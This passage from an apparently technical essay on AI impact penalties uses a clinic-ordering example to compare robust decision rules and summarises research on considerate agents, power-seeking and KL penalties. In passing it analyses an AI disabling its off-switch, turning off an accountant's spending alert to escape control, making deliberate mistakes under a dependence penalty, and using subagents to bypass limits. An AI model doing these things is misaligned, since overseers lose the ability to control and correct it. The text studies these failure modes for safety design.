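In the clinic nobody has to react within seconds, but the nurse can still become less reliable as a fallback. Suppose that when the clinic buys its AI, the nurse notices every missing order and gets a replacement in on time in 95% of cases, so $p = 0.95$. After a year of reliable orders from the AI, the nurse notices three in four missing orders, and notices them later, so only 80% of those replacements arrive in time. This gives $p = 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.60$. The table uses the absolute measure, with a reward of 30 for any order and a scale factor of 1.

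| Order | Penalty, $p = 0.95$ | Penalty, $p = 0.60$ | Worth to the AI, $p = 0.95$ | Worth to the AI, $p = 0.60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12.5 | 30 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Careless | 37.5 | 20 | −7.5 | 10 |

Within the year the AI switches from careful to careless orders because the nurse has come to rely on it, as happened in the clinic whose designer measured $p$ every January. If the penalty counts only losses, it stays at zero for the careful order but still falls from 37.5 to 20 for the careless one.

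The fall in $p$ from 0.95 to 0.60 is invented, and it is larger than any decline in the colonoscopy studies. If $p$ fell by a fifth, to 0.76, the penalties would be 22 for the careful order and 28 for the careless one, so the AI would still order carefully. But if the nurse's orders also served 80 patients instead of 90, the baseline would be 70.4, and the careless order would again have the smaller penalty, 20.4 against 29.6. Small losses in attention and skill can therefore combine to make the AI order carelessly, even when neither loss would do so alone.

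The growing dependence is an effect of the AI. If the AI fell silent for a week, the clinic would now serve 70 patients on average instead of 87.5. A stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts could count this effect, as it counted the assistant's messages to the manager. Suppose each of 35 careful orders lowers $p$ by 0.01. If the designer compares a silent week after each order with the same silent week had that order not been placed, each order adds 0.5 to the penalty, for a total of 17.5. This works only if the model includes the nurse's growing trust.

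Even then, the extra penalty for creating dependence mostly penalizes reliable work, because the nurse stops checking when orders are careful and stays alert when they are careless. At 0.5 per order, the penalty is too small to affect the AI's choice here. If the designer raised it enough to change that choice, the AI would have a reason to make occasional mistakes.

Keeping the nurse in practice seems better than penalizing the AI for being dependable. The nurse could place the real orders by hand for one week in every month, since practice made drivers one second faster on their second take-over. This would also give the clinic a regular measurement of $h$. But a nurse who knows which week it is practises only ordering. To keep the nurse in practice at noticing as well, the clinic would have to stop the AI without telling the nurse, and have somebody else watch the shelves so that no patient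 goes without medicine.

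## What should be assumed about people who cannot be predicted?

Even a clinic that keeps its nurse in practice at ordering supplies knows only roughly the probability $p$ that the nurse will notice low stock and order in time. Suppose the evidence allows any $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9. This range is the designer's uncertainty set, the human responses that the designer is not willing to rule out. The designer still has to compute a penalty from it.

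The usual words for caution are confusing here because optimism about people raises the baseline and increases the penalty on a harmful AI, while pessimism reduces it. Planning for incompetent operators is careful engineering, but a penalty designer who assumes an incompetent nurse lets a careless order through, because the order's penalty is 0 at $p = 0.2$ and 35 at $p = 0.9$. Below, "worst case" means the value in the set that gives an action its largest penalty.

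| Range of $p$ | Measure | Worst case, careful order | Worst case, careless order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | absolute | 30 | 35 |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | absolute | 50 | 35 |
| either | losses only | 0 | 35 |

Under the absolute measure, the careful order looks worst next to an inattentive nurse and the careless order looks worst next to an attentive one. Widening the range downward therefore raises the penalty only for the careful order, so a designer who admits to knowing less ends up favouring carelessness. If the range runs from $p_{lo}$ to $p_{hi}$, the careful order has the smaller worst-case penalty when

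$$60 - 50\,p_{lo} < 50\,p_{hi} - 10, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{p_{lo}+p_{hi}}{2} > 0.7$$

The ranking also flips at this point when $p$ is known. Taking the worst case ranks the orders the same way as using the midpoint of the range, so it adds no protection against ranking them wrongly.

If the penalty counts only losses, the largest penalty always comes from the top of the range, so the designer only needs to estimate the best that people could plausibly have managed without the AI. This also helps when people come to depend on the AI. If the nurse stops checking after a year of reliable deliveries, the penalty for the careless order stays at 35 as long as the designer doesn't lower that estimate. However, as in the gridworld experiments, an AI whose penalty ignores gains may disable its off-switch.

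### Averaging, worst cases and regret

Let $U$ be the uncertainty set and $v(a,p)$ the AI's reward for action $a$ minus its penalty when the nurse has probability $p$. As before, any order earns 30 and the scale factor is 1. Three common rules for choosing an action are

$$\text{average: } \max_a \mathbb{E}_{p}\,[v(a,p)] \qquad \text{worst case: } \max_a \min_{p \in U} v(a,p)$$

$$\text{minimax regret: } \min_a \max_{p \in U}\Big[\max_{a'} v(a',p) - v(a,p)\Big]$$

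An action's regret is how far it falls short of the best action for that $p$. The next table uses the absolute measure, and the average treats all values in the range as equally likely. Lower numbers are better in the last two rows.

| Rule and range of $p$ | Careful | Careless | Nothing | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 0.6 to 0.9 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | careful |
| Average, 0.2 to 0.9 | −2.5 | 12.5 | 0 | careless |
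| Worst case, 0.6 to 0.9 | 0 | −5 | 0 | careful or nothing |
| Worst case, 0.2 to 0.9 | −20 | −5 | 0 | nothing |
| Largest regret, 0.6 to 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 15 | careful |
| Largest regret, 0.2 to 0.9 | 50 | 20 | 30 | careless |

Averaging requires a probability for every value of $p$, and designers cannot confirm those probabilities from any record. Given the same evidence, a designer who thinks high values more likely, so that the mean over the wide range is 0.75, gets a careful AI, while one who treats all values in that range as equally likely gets a careless AI.

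If the AI plans for the worst case, it may do nothing. Doing nothing always has a penalty of 0, whatever the nurse is like, because it leaves the world exactly as the baseline describes it. Any other action must score above 0 under the least favourable assumption about the nurse. If the nurse's true $p$ is 0.2 and the AI does nothing, the clinic serves 50 patients, when a careful order would have let it serve 100. Raising the reward to 40 makes the AI act again, but over the wide range of $p$ it then orders carelessly.

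Counting only losses doesn't remove this risk. Suppose the designer also can't rule out that the clinic would install a better machine that serves 140 patients. Compared with that machine, the careful order loses 40, which is more than the reward, so the AI does nothing. Minimax regret handles this case better. The careful order is 10 worse than doing nothing if the better machine would have come, but 30 better if only the nurse is there. The largest regrets are 10 for the careful order, 30 for doing nothing and 60 for the careless order, so the AI orders carefully.

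But minimax regret can't correct for a penalty that ranks the orders badly, because it treats the penalty at each $p$ as accurate. With the absolute measure, it chooses the careless order over the wide range.

Doing nothing has no penalty only if the designer uses the same $p$ for the actual world and the idle world. If the nurse were inattentive in the actual world but attentive in the baseline, an idle AI would get a penalty of $85 - 50 = 35$. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, work with the difference between a new policy and an existing baseline policy. Their method improves on the baseline where the model is accurate and falls back to it elsewhere. In the clinic, an AI that maximised its smallest possible gain in patients over the baseline would order carefully, because that adds at least 15 patients for any $p$ up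 to 0.9. But this requires a reward for patients served, which the designer left out. Petrik and colleagues also show that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and they use an approximation.

### What the rules do in experiments

Nobody seems to have compared these rules for impact penalties, but researchers have compared them for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained agents to play three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The nine training partners included one that always cooperated, one that always defected and one that copied its opponent's last move.

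| Training rule | Average score | Score with worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Worst case | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Each rule did best on its own criterion. The worst-case agent mostly defected, and its regret of 9 is the gap between three rounds of mutual defection (3 points) and three rounds of mutual cooperation (12). Because training kept matching it with a partner that always defected, it never learned how to play with one willing to cooperate. Villin and colleagues also warn that a worst-case rule may train an agent only with partners against whom every policy does equally badly, so the agent learns nothing. Minimax regret gives these partners no weight because no policy could have done better with them, but it requires computing the best possible response to every partner.

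Their second test was a cooking game in which two players earn 20 points for each tomato soup they deliver. With partners the agents had never met, the worst-case agent averaged 196 points, the minimax regret agent 172 and the agent trained on an average of partners 151. With the least helpful partner, they scored 66, 65 and 34 respectively. The worst-case agent's lead on the average is surprising. Villin and colleagues suggest that focusing on difficult partners acts as a curriculum that speeds up learning. The regret agent may have scored lower because the estimates of the best responses were rough. These results come from three training runs per method.

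The theoretical guarantee applies only to partners close to those in training. If every new partner is within distance $\epsilon$ of a training partner, the worst-case score falls by less than

$$\frac{\epsilon\, T^2\, \lVert\rho\rVert_\infty}{2}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$ the largest payoff in one round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, $\epsilon$ was 0.5, so the allowed drop is $0.5 \times 9 \times 5 / 2 = 11.25$. That says nothing about an agent whose worst score was 3 in a game where nobody can score below 0. The agent did keep its 3 points with 512 new partners, but the guarantee doesn't explain why. For a designer, the practical lesson is that a robust rule protects against people who resemble someone in the uncertainty set.

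### Between trust and suspicion

A range with hard edges treats $p = 0.6$ as possible and $p = 0.59$ as impossible. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, replace the edges with a gradual price. Their agent has a forecast of what the others will do, and it plans against an imaginary opponent that can depart from the forecast but pays for the distance. For the clinic, the same idea gives the penalty

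$$\max_p \Big[\, d\big(x, b(p)\big) - m\,(p - \hat p)^2 \,\Big]$$

where $x$ is the number of patients served, $b(p)$ the baseline, $d$ the absolute difference, $\hat p$ the forecast for the nurse and $m$ the price of departing from it. If $m$ is very large, the penalty simply trusts the forecast. At $m = 0$ it is the worst case over all possible nurses. The table assumes a forecast of 0.8.

| $m$ | Penalty, careful order | Penalty, careless order | AI's choice with a reward of 30 |
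|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 20 | 30 | careful |
| 250 | 22.5 | 32.5 | careful |
| 50 | 32.5 | 38 | nothing |
| 20 | 47.2 | 39.2 | nothing |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | nothing |

Moderate doubt raises both penalties equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. The AI stops acting once $m$ falls to about 62, and the ranking reverses at about 33. A designer can therefore add some caution to a good forecast without much harm, but the method still depends on a good forecast.

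Velasevic and colleagues measured the effect of such caution in small simulated control problems. In one, a central unit and four outer units each try to reach a target with little effort. When the outer units behaved as predicted, the central unit's cost (the quantity it tries to minimise) was 2.45 if it trusted the forecast and 4.51 if it was cautious. When two of the four worked against it, the costs were 19.70 and 9.18 respectively. Caution therefore raised the cost by about 2 when the forecast was right and lowered it by about 10.5 when the forecast was this badly wrong, so it lowers the expected cost if the chance of such an error is above roughly 16%. In another problem, a partner's behaviour differed from the forecast by a random amount. The cautious policy cut the median cost from 5.18 to 4.40 and the 95th-percentile cost from 43.74 to 33.03, but it did worse when the errors were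 small.

More caution did not always help firms in a simulated market, which earned 46.3 with little caution, 53.0 with a moderate amount and 48.5 with more. All these agents minimise their own costs, so the results show the shape of the trade-off but don't give a value of $m$ for an impact penalty.

### Bounds without a probability

A designer could also decline to choose a single number and report only what holds for every $p$ in the set:

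$$\Big[\min_{p \in U} d\big(x, b(p)\big),\; \max_{p \in U} d\big(x, b(p)\big)\Big]$$

For $p$ between 0.2 and 0.9, the absolute penalty is between 15 and 50 for the careful order and between 0 and 35 for the careless one. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish which order has the smaller impact. Bounds on gains and losses are more useful. Compared with doing nothing, the careful order adds between 15 and 50 patients, and the careless one loses between 0 and 35, so the designer can approve the careful order without knowing anything more about the nurse.

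Bounds often don't settle whether an action helps or harms. An order that serves 70 patients could serve 20 more than would have been served without the AI, or 15 fewer. Somebody has to decide such cases, and if the rule is to wait whenever the bounds include a loss, a wide enough set of possible behaviors again leads to an AI that does nothing.

The unknown $p$ may also depend on the AI. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) deals with uncertainty that no single probability describes, and with environments where people respond to the policy they expect an agent to follow. It cites a result by Bell and colleagues that in such environments, a common kind of learning agent can settle only on ratifiable policies and may miss the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if the agent would still choose it once everyone expects it.

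In the clinic whose designer measured $p$ every January, neither policy was ratifiable, because the nurse's reaction to each policy gave the other a lower penalty. Careful ordering becomes ratifiable if the penalty counts only losses and the designer fixes the upper limit at 0.9, because its penalty is then zero whatever the nurse comes to expect.

### Being considerate of unknown people

The rules so far concern a nurse whose behaviour is uncertain, but a designer may also not know who the people are or what they want. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) builds this kind of uncertainty into the reward of a reinforcement learning agent. In its example, an AI cooks in a shared student kitchen before other people use it.

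The AI has a set $\mathcal{V}$ of possible value functions. Each one, $V(s)$, gives the total reward that somebody could expect to collect starting from state $s$. A probability $P(V)$ says how likely each is. The functions could belong to different people, or they could be different guesses about one person. The AI receives its normal reward $r_1$ while it works, and a further amount when it finishes in a final state $s'$:

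$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(\mathcal{V}, P, s')$$

The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the AI values its own reward and other people's, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Alamdari and colleagues propose three versions of $F$, where $s_0$ is the starting state:

| Criterion | $F$ |
|---|---|
| Expected value for others | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ |
| Worst case | $\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$ |
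| No credit for improvement | $\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big)$ |

An example with a doll shows how the three criteria differ. Six agents enter a room by different doors, and each wants to play with the doll but loses 1 unit of reward for every step. The AI plays first and decides where to leave the doll. If it uses the expected value, it leaves the doll near most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it picks the spot that minimizes the distance for the agent who is furthest away. Under the third criterion, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make things worse for one agent and it gets no credit for helping the others.

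The worst-case criterion doesn't account for how likely each value function is, so a visitor with one chance in a million of turning up has as much influence on where the doll goes as someone who lives there. The third criterion allows some offsetting, because the AI can harm a person and then do just enough good to make up for it.

### Kitchens, keys and fences

Alamdari and colleagues compared the expected-value version with two alternatives in four kitchen tasks. One alternative had no added reward. The other, based on the 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues but without its baseline, assumed that the next user would have the AI's own abilities. Each entry gives the AI's extra steps, then the next person's, compared with what each would need starting from the original kitchen. A dash means the next person couldn't do their task.

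| Task | No added reward | Next user assumed to be like the AI | *Be Considerate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, – | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, – | 1, – | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, – | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, an inconsiderate AI leaves the fridge open and spoils the food. In the peanut task, the next cook has an allergy, so the AI has to disinfect the surfaces instead of just wiping them. In the salt task, a tall AI that expects the next person to be like itself puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter person takes longer to get it. In the last task, the AI turns the oven on for the next person, which saves them two steps. The peanut and salt results are evidence against penalties that measure only the AI's own abilities, such as relative reachability and attainable utility.

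The Craft-World experiments test how much an agent needs to care about others. Agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box, but the factory has only one key. In an earlier version of the same paper, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also report results for two agents working at the same time, one of which follows a fixed routine. The scores are negative because each step subtracts 1.

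| Weight on the other agent, $\alpha_2$ | Caring agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the AI gives the other agent too little weight, it takes the key with it. By returning the key, the AI loses 1 point and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so it starts returning the key at $\alpha_2 = 1/90 \approx 0.011$. When the weight is above 1, the AI lets the other agent use the key first, which shifts a loss of 8 points from the other agent to the AI and leaves their total unchanged. In the version where the agents take turns, a still higher weight led the AI to carry extra materials for the next agent, and the average result for the two got worse.

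Any $\alpha_2$ between 0.011 and 1 gives the same good behaviour, which is encouraging for a designer who is unsure of the right weight. But the range is this wide because the other agent loses 100 points without the key. Preventing a smaller harm would require a higher weight.

Caring a great deal about one person can also lead the AI to interfere with someone else. In another example, agent 2 loses 20 whenever somebody walks through its garden. With $\alpha_2 = 1$ the AI walks around the garden. With $\alpha_2 = 10$ it also spends 50 on a fence to keep others out, because preventing one trespass now counts as $10 \times 20 = 200$. A third agent then has to take a longer route.

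### What the method assumes about people

*Be Considerate* assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies, meaning that people keep their habits. But if the AI always preheats the oven, people will come to expect it and may stop checking, as the clinic's nurse did. The method cannot represent this change. In most of the experiments, the AI also knew exactly what the next agent wanted, so they test how considerate the AI is more than how it handles uncertainty.

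The third criterion uses the starting state as its baseline, which works in the kitchen because nobody else acts until the AI has finished. This baseline would have the same fault in a clinic as in the sushi gridworld, because the AI's reward would fall as patients used up the medicine. Alamdari and colleagues leave other baselines to future work, and an inaction baseline would again require predicting what people would do without the AI.

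Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that an inaccurate distribution over value functions may lead the AI to do harm. They suggest that designers could learn the distribution by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but offer no method for doing so. People's rewards may be on very different scales, so one person with large losses can determine the worst case. Since the added amount arrives only at the end, an AI that expects it to be negative may prefer never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal AI does finish if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting and finishing is always possible.

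Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, present the method as a way to respect people with different values. They suggest giving more weight to people who are worse off, or letting the members of a group vote on a shared value function. The paper has no new experiments, and neither suggestion covers the case where the people are unknown.

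Two papers widen what counts as harm to others. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines side effects by what other agents can still do afterwards, for AI systems that plan with explicit logical rules. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) considers effects on what people know and believe, and extends an existing method to some of these cases. The nurse's belief that a silent AI has placed the order is an effect of this kind.

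### Making the range smaller

Since a wide range leads to careless or idle AIs, narrowing it may help more than choosing a better rule. One way is to exclude people who would behave absurdly. *ROTATE* (2025) trains agents to minimise their worst-case regret over competent teammates only. In the clinic, excluding incompetent nurses might raise the lower limit from 0.2 to 0.6. Under the absolute measure, this changes which order has the smaller worst-case penalty. If the penalty counts only losses, it has no effect because the upper limit stays the same, so the designer doesn't have to decide how incompetent people might be.

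Rules for people can also narrow the range. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) considers agents that each plan as if all the others will follow a default policy, which can lead to very bad results if they don't. It defines a system as $\alpha$-robust if each agent $i$ is guaranteed at least $\alpha E_i$, where $E_i$ is what the agent would expect if the others kept to the default. If the clinic expects its nurse to serve 80 patients without the AI but might get only 50, the corresponding $\alpha$ is 0.625. A rule that someone checks the shelves every Friday might raise the minimum to 70 and $\alpha$ to 0.875. The paper's guarantee holds only if the others also follow their own best plans, so it doesn't cover a nurse who panics.

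The AI could also ask. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet, and the others involve opening a door or moving boxes. The user hasn't said which of these the robot may change. Treating everything unknown as forbidden is safe, but then the robot may have no permitted route at all. The robot may interrupt the user once, with a question about a limited number of items. It picks the question $q$ with the smallest maximum regret,

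$$\mathrm{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big]$$

where $c$ is the set of things that the user would in fact allow, $q'$ is another question of the same size, and $u(q,c)$ is the value of the best safe plan after the answer to $q$. Things that no good plan would change, such as a box in a distant corner, are never worth asking about.

Suppose again that the clinic's supplier can fill only the careless order, but now the designer doesn't know whether the nurse is on leave, so $p$ could be anything from 0 to 0.9. If the penalty counts only losses, the order's worst-case penalty is 35, and the AI does nothing. One question about the staff rota would settle the matter. If the nurse is on leave, the AI should place the order because it helps. If the nurse is at work and $p$ is between 0.6 and 0.9, the nurse will serve between 70 and 85 patients on average, and the AI is right not to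 order.

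## Can an impact penalty avoid predicting people?

Asking about the staff rota narrows the range of $p$, the probability that the nurse notices low stock and orders in time, but the penalty still depends on that range. Researchers have proposed several measures that seem not to need $p$, but most still require a forecast of people, either a smaller one or one made at a different step. These measures include limiting only the AI's own power, comparing broad statistics about the world, replacing the no-op with an ordinary way of doing the job, and measuring what people are able to do instead of what they would do.

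### Limiting only the AI's own power

Alex Turner distinguishes between using an impact penalty to stop a capable AI from seizing power and using it to prevent ordinary side effects, such as broken vases. He thinks that if the AI is superhuman, preventing side effects is hopeless without also preventing it from seizing power. He conjectures that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe because power helps with almost any goal, and an AI that takes resources leaves fewer for everyone else. If he is right, an AI that gains no power would leave people's prospects roughly intact, and its designer wouldn't need to know who those people are or what they want. Turner wrote in a forum discussion that it shouldn't be necessary to account for other agents' power directly. He thinks the minimal workable design just keeps the AI from gaining much power for itself, which attainable utility preservation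 tries to do.

In the clinic, this removes $p$. A careless order leaves the AI as able as before to pursue other goals, so the penalty is zero regardless of what the nurse would have done. But the measure also ignores the patients who go without medicine. Turner accepts this limit. He wrote that a vase breaking on the other side of the planet would never show up in the AI's attainable utility, and that a penalty covering such effects would need a richer description of the world.

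An AI's power depends on whether anyone would stop it, so a designer calculating that power still has to take people into account. Suppose the ordering AI can spend £1,000 a week, and the designer measures its power as the most it could spend in ten weeks. The AI has one chance either to get its weekly limit raised to £5,000 or to turn off the alert that tells an accountant about unusual spending.

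| Model of the accountant | Most the AI could spend now | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from turning off the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the AI one week after an alert | £1,000 | £4,000 | £9,000 |
| Never steps in | £10,000 | £40,000 | £0 |

Neither model is the cautious choice for both actions. A designer who assumes a passive accountant overestimates the value of the higher limit and finds no value in escaping the accountant's control. Escaping control is what a limit on power most needs to prevent, but the penalty applies to it only if the designer predicts that people would otherwise step in. This prediction may still be easier than the one for the idle world, since the clinic can write down who checks spending and how often.

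### Does the danger need a second player?

Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, accepts that capable agents tend to seek power. In the same discussion, he argued that this becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more power-seeking parties with imperfectly aligned goals interact in the same environment. He therefore looks for models with at least two players.

Turner asked Holtman whether he meant that the AI needs a model of other agents' power. Holtman replied that he was thinking more of the AI's designers. He had run into the problem in his work on AI systems that accept correction. One of his safety properties concerned control, meaning the power one party has over another's future goals and so over its resources. To define the property, he had to add elements to the model that the AI's reward function never used.

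A measure with one player can miss a shift in power between people. Suppose the clinic's AI drafts a contract that gives the clinic's owner sole control of the only pharmacy in town. The AI has no access to the pharmacy, so its own power doesn't change, but every other clinic now depends on the owner. A designer can detect this change only with a model that includes the owner and the other clinics. Drawing on Armstrong's work on subagents, Naiff and Goel also conclude that an AI can bypass a limit on its gains in ability by creating a subagent, while a penalty on losses of ability doesn't have this loophole.

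Turner and Holtman were partly answering different questions. Turner was describing what the AI has to calculate, while Holtman was describing what its designers have to understand before they can trust the calculation. Holtman seems right about the designers, since in the accountant example even the AI's own power depends on a second player. Turner also said he was starting to study power-seeking with several players.

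### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein approach the problem from the other side, by describing the world in so much detail that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of it. Besides the Shanghai stock exchange, their list of facts includes the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. They expect to need millions or billions of such facts, hence the name "twenty billion questions". Two worlds count as the same if every fact on the list agrees:

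$$v \cong w \quad\text{if and only if}\quad V_v = V_w$$

The penalty is then the formula from the election example,

$$R = \max_w \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|$$

where $X$ means that the signal turned the AI on. Nobody has to measure the facts, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. They don't need careful definitions either. The closing figures could be whatever comes out of a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange doesn't exist and the wire carries noise. The designers do have to leave out facts that are tied too closely to the AI, such as its own electricity use, although the consumption of a whole county would be fine.

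The closing figures of a stock exchange depend on many people's decisions, so $P(V_w \mid \neg X)$ still contains a forecast of people. For small effects, this forecast hardly matters. Suppose a region has 1,000 clinics, each serving 90 patients if its nurse notices low stock and 40 otherwise, and one of the facts is whether at least 60,000 patients get their medicine. If only one clinic has an AI, the AI's order changes the regional total by at most 60, which almost never decides the answer, so the penalty is close to zero whether the order is careful or careless. Even if the threshold were exactly at the expected total, the order could change the probability by only about 4 percentage points, assuming $p = 0.8$ at every other clinic.

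If the same AI orders carelessly for all 1,000 clinics, 50,000 patients get their medicine. If the nurses are attentive ($p = 0.8$), about 80,000 would have got it without the AI, so the penalty is 1, the maximum. If they are inattentive ($p = 0.2$), the number would have been about 50,000, so the penalty is 0. Predicting people therefore matters just as much for large effects, which are what Armstrong and Levinstein want to catch.

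These examples compare one fact at a time, but the formula compares whole combinations of facts, which causes a separate problem when the list is long. Suppose the list contains 300 independent yes-or-no facts, each with even odds if the AI is off. Every combination then has a probability of $2^{-300}$. If the AI makes one fact certain, half of the combinations become impossible and the others double in probability, so $R$ is only $2^{-300}$. The penalty becomes large only if the AI makes nearly the whole list predictable. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. Taking the largest change in the probability of any single fact would solve this problem.

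Naiff and Goel restate the proposal with a list of numerical features $\Phi$ and compare the actual state with the baseline feature by feature:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert \Phi(s_t) - \Phi^b_t \rVert_\infty\,\big]$$

The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest difference in any feature. This version of the penalty responds to a change in a single feature, but also to random differences. Two separate simulations of the stock exchange give different closing figures even if the AI does nothing in both, so an idle AI could receive a penalty.

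Naiff and Goel also discuss an older objection about which features to include. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have slightly shifted the Earth's balance, and that within a billion years this will noticeably change the orbits of the planets. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. The designer therefore has to choose features that people care about. Broad statistics reduce the need to predict how individuals behave, but the designer still has to know what matters to them.

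### A default policy in place of the no-op

If the baseline is a simple policy that keeps doing the job, nobody has to predict how people would cope without the AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested using a safe but mediocre policy as the baseline, and Turner suggested training a "dumber" one. Suppose the clinic's default policy repeats last month's order, and 80 patients get their medicine. The penalty is then 20 for the careful order and 30 for the careless one, and neither depends on $p$.

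The designer can also measure the 80 directly by letting the default policy place the order in randomly chosen weeks. This is a big advantage over the no-op because the clinic never has to run without a delivery.

The figure still includes some human behaviour. Perhaps the repeated order covers only 70 patients, and the nurse tops it up by hand for another 10. If the nurse stops doing this, the baseline falls to 70, and the penalties become 30 for the careful order and 20 for the careless one. This change of 10 patients reverses the ranking, so the designer would have to keep running the trial weeks. But the forecast is now about a monthly routine with good records.

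Another default is to hand the decision to a person. Marklund and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal by the AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, in which the agent can delegate to a human at every step. The reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. In the clinic, the nurse would get a request to place the order each week, so the nurse would no longer have to notice that an order was needed. If the nurse's order serves 90 patients, the penalties are 10 for the careful order and 40 for the careless one. The designer still has to know how well the nurse orders, but can find out by having the agent sometimes delegate.

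Developers of language models already use a learned default, although they use it to limit behaviour in general and not as an impact penalty. According to *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do*, all the most advanced language models at the time of writing were reinforcement learning agents with a penalty for departing from a "base policy" that only predicts. The standard measure of departure is the KL divergence,

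$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's policy and $\pi_0$ the base policy. The formula compares actions instead of outcomes. Nobody has to predict what happens in the clinic after an order, and the idle world doesn't come into it.

But the base policy is a forecast of the trusted person it imitates. Suppose it has learned from 100 orders by an expert, all careful. A simple Bayesian rule, which adds one imaginary careful order and one imaginary careless one, puts the chance that the expert's next order is careless at $1/102$. An AI that always orders carelessly then has a KL penalty of $\log 102 \approx 4.6$. If the expert never orders carelessly, a perfect forecast would make the penalty infinite. In a situation with no records, such as the first recall of a drug, the rule gives even odds, and the penalty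 for a careless order is only $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. An AI that gains from careless orders would therefore have a reason to bring about unfamiliar situations.

The paper proves more generally that the KL constraint is no longer reliable for controlling an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy. KL divergence is also a poor measure of impact, because it heavily penalizes harmless actions that the expert rarely takes and doesn't penalize harmful ones that the expert takes every day.

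### What people remain able to do

A designer could also measure whether the AI leaves people able to pursue their goals, instead of predicting which goals they will pursue. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes such a measure.

For each goal $g$ that a person might have, $V(s,g)$ is the probability that the person reaches it from state $s$ if they try. The person's power, in bits, is

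$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V(s,g)^2$$

Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals that the person can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power so that giving more power to someone who already has a choice can't make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options.

The AI doesn't need to know or guess anybody's actual goals, but it does need a model of how people behave when they have a given goal. The 2025 paper uses

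$$\pi_h = \nu_h\,\pi^0_h + (1-\nu_h)\,\text{softmax}_{\beta_h}(Q_h)$$

With probability $\nu_h$, the person follows a habit or social norm $\pi^0_h$. Otherwise they make a noisily rational choice, which gets more accurate as $\beta_h$ rises. The values $Q_h$ depend on what the person believes other people will do. Heitzig and Potham also assume that the person expects the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out, because this rewards the AI for making commitments. They don't claim the assumption is realistic.

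In the clinic example, much depends on this model. Suppose the AI has gone silent, and the nurse might want either to have medicine in stock at the end of the month or to save the money. Saving the money is easy, but the chance of getting the medicine depends on whether the nurse realises that somebody has to order it.

| Model of the nurse | Chance of getting the medicine, if that is the goal | Power |
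|---|---|---|
| Always notices | 1 | 1 bit |
| Attentive | 0.8 | 0.71 bits |
| Trusts the silent AI | 0.2 | 0.06 bits |

The middle column is the old $p$. The AI no longer has to forecast what the nurse wants, but it still has to forecast what the nurse would do about it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem, warning that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world, and so "wishful thinking", particularly about the numbers that describe human behaviour.

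The paper's only experiment has a single simulated human, in a gridworld where a locked door separates the human from part of the room. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go. This is good evidence that the measure can produce helpful behaviour, but the human's behaviour came from the same kind of model that the robot used, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong.

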